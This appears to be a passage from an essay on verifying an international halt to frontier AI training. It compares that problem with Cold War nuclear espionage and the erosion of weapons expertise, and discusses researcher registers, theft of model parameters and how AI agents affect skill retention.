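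Privacy is a serious objection even without lie detectors. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression, to suppress legitimate research or to extend surveillance. Having an official from the researcher's own country at an interview protects the researcher from foreign pressure, but could discourage them from reporting that country's violations. A register would also help spies and recruiters identify whom to approach. Inspectors could reduce the harm by asking only agreed questions and keeping the register short, though a shorter register is easier to evade.

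The most basic limitation of all these methods is that they look for people. Scher writes that a secret project now needs both experts and chips, but that once AI systems can do the research, it will need only chips. Agents have not reached that point, since researchers still step in on many of their longer tasks. But agents already do part of the work, so a secret project could need fewer people today than the contributor lists suggest. Even if AI did all the research, a project would still need some people, at least to give orders and maintain the machines.

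### What a spy could carry away

Know-how can also reach another country without any experts moving there. Soviet spies in the wartime atomic bomb project passed about 10,000 pages of technical material. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, and the second copy helped convince Soviet leaders that the first was not a trick. An idea like this is the easiest thing to steal, because it is short and another physicist can understand it.

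Other spies supplied engineering details, such as plans of an enrichment plant, and small physical samples, including 162 micrograms of enriched uranium. A large set of documents can contain a good deal of practical know-how, but not the judgement of the people who wrote them. Even without spies, the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb within a few years.

One stolen bomb design did more than save the Soviet Union time. Britain and the United States had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore, and the Soviet Union would have needed longer to make a uranium bomb from the poor ore that was left. The stolen design let it use plutonium, which was easier to make from poor ore. Similarly, stealing a method of training good models on fewer chips would weaken any agreement that relied on counting chips. This is partly why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips.

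A spy could take more from an AI developer than from a nuclear weapons program. Code, data recipes, the results of failed experiments and a model's parameters are all stored as files, although the parameters take up far more space. Anyone with suitable chips can run a stolen model immediately, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to build the bomb.

In the 1940s, nobody could steal an expert's sense of which problems were worth pursuing. The closest alternative was to bring the expert to your own country, and Soviet officials made limited use of spies who had fled to them, such as George Koval, whom they did not fully trust. AI agents now have some of that judgement, and a thief who copied an agent would get its skill too. If agents keep improving at research, protecting their parameters may do more to keep the skill from spreading than watching the people who trained them.

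### Whether a long halt would erode the skill

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that weapons design might partly die out if nobody practised it for two generations. Scher and colleagues think a halt to AI development could last for decades, so the skill of training frontier models might partly die out too.

The number of experienced people would certainly fall. If 500 people have the skill, 10 per cent leave each year and nobody new learns it, about 174 remain after ten years and 61 after twenty. Those who remained would also be out of practice. The teams would break up much sooner, and the habits that let their members work together would be lost.

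But under the draft treaty, people could still get plenty of practice by running existing models, training small ones without permission, and training models of up to 10²⁴ operations under supervision. The largest run allowed would be less than a hundredth the size of the one for xAI's Grok 3, which in February 2025 became the first model thought to have passed 10²⁶ operations. Engineers would keep the skills needed for small runs but lose those that matter only on tens of thousands of chips, such as deciding when to intervene in a run that costs millions of dollars a day. American weapons laboratories have been in a similar position since the United States stopped full nuclear tests in 1992.

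AI developers would also leave logs, code and checkpoints for a later team to start from. Some of the software would no longer run on newer chips, but a competent team might need only months to adapt it.

AI agents make a lasting loss of this knowledge even less likely. People forget and retire, but a model that can choose experiments and find errors in training code will do both just as well after twenty years in storage. Governments could ask companies to delete such models or lock them away, but they could not recall those whose parameters are already public.

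A government that wanted the skill to fade would also have to decide what to do with the experts. In 1994 several countries set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so they would not sell their services elsewhere. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI researchers who lose their jobs in a halt. This would make the researchers easier to track and give them less reason to join a secret project. But it would also keep them together and practicing, so the skill would last longer than if they had moved to other careers.
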